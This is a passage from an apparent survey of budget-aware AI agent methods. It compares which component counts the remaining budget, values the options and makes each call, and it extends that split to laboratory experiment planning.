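### Who does the arithmetic, and who makes the choice?

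| Method | Who keeps count | Who values the options | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqRoute | Software | Small trained network | The same network |
| Training with overspending penalties | Software | Trained language model | The same model |
| AnySearch | Trained language model | The same model | The same model |
| Value tree | Software | Language model scores, a formula weights them | The formula picks the branch, the model picks the action |
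| INTENT | Software | Planner estimates the cost of the model's plan | Model proposes, planner can reject |
| Calibrate-Then-Act | Nobody needs to | Estimator gives probabilities, model compares options | Language model |

Software should calculate the remaining budget whenever it can. The calculation takes almost no compute, and the software can also check whether the budget covers the next call, which would have stopped the agent with 12 credits from spending 23. AnySearch shows that a model can learn to count its own searches, but this is useful mainly where no harness can count them.

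Valuing the options is harder, and it remains difficult when the job is moved out of the language model. The value tree depends on the model's judgement of its own progress, INTENT on records of which tools work, and Calibrate-Then-Act on an estimator that isn't confidently wrong. If a new tool has no record, INTENT has little evidence for judging its value, while a language model can at least read the tool's description.

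The agent and the outer algorithm can share the decision about which calls to make. INTENT can reject a call, but if the agent proposes the same call again and it fits the remaining budget, INTENT allows it on the assumption that the agent needs it. It seems sensible to let the agent overrule a forecast that may be wrong, but not a hard budget limit.

A laboratory could divide the work in a similar way. The harness would count the runs, and the surrogate model would predict the yield, with an uncertainty, for each promising set of conditions. The language model would then compare these conditions using the number of runs left and its knowledge of chemistry. LMABO's model had no such predictions. The box experiment suggests that even a small model could do the arithmetic for one or two remaining runs, but not for 20.
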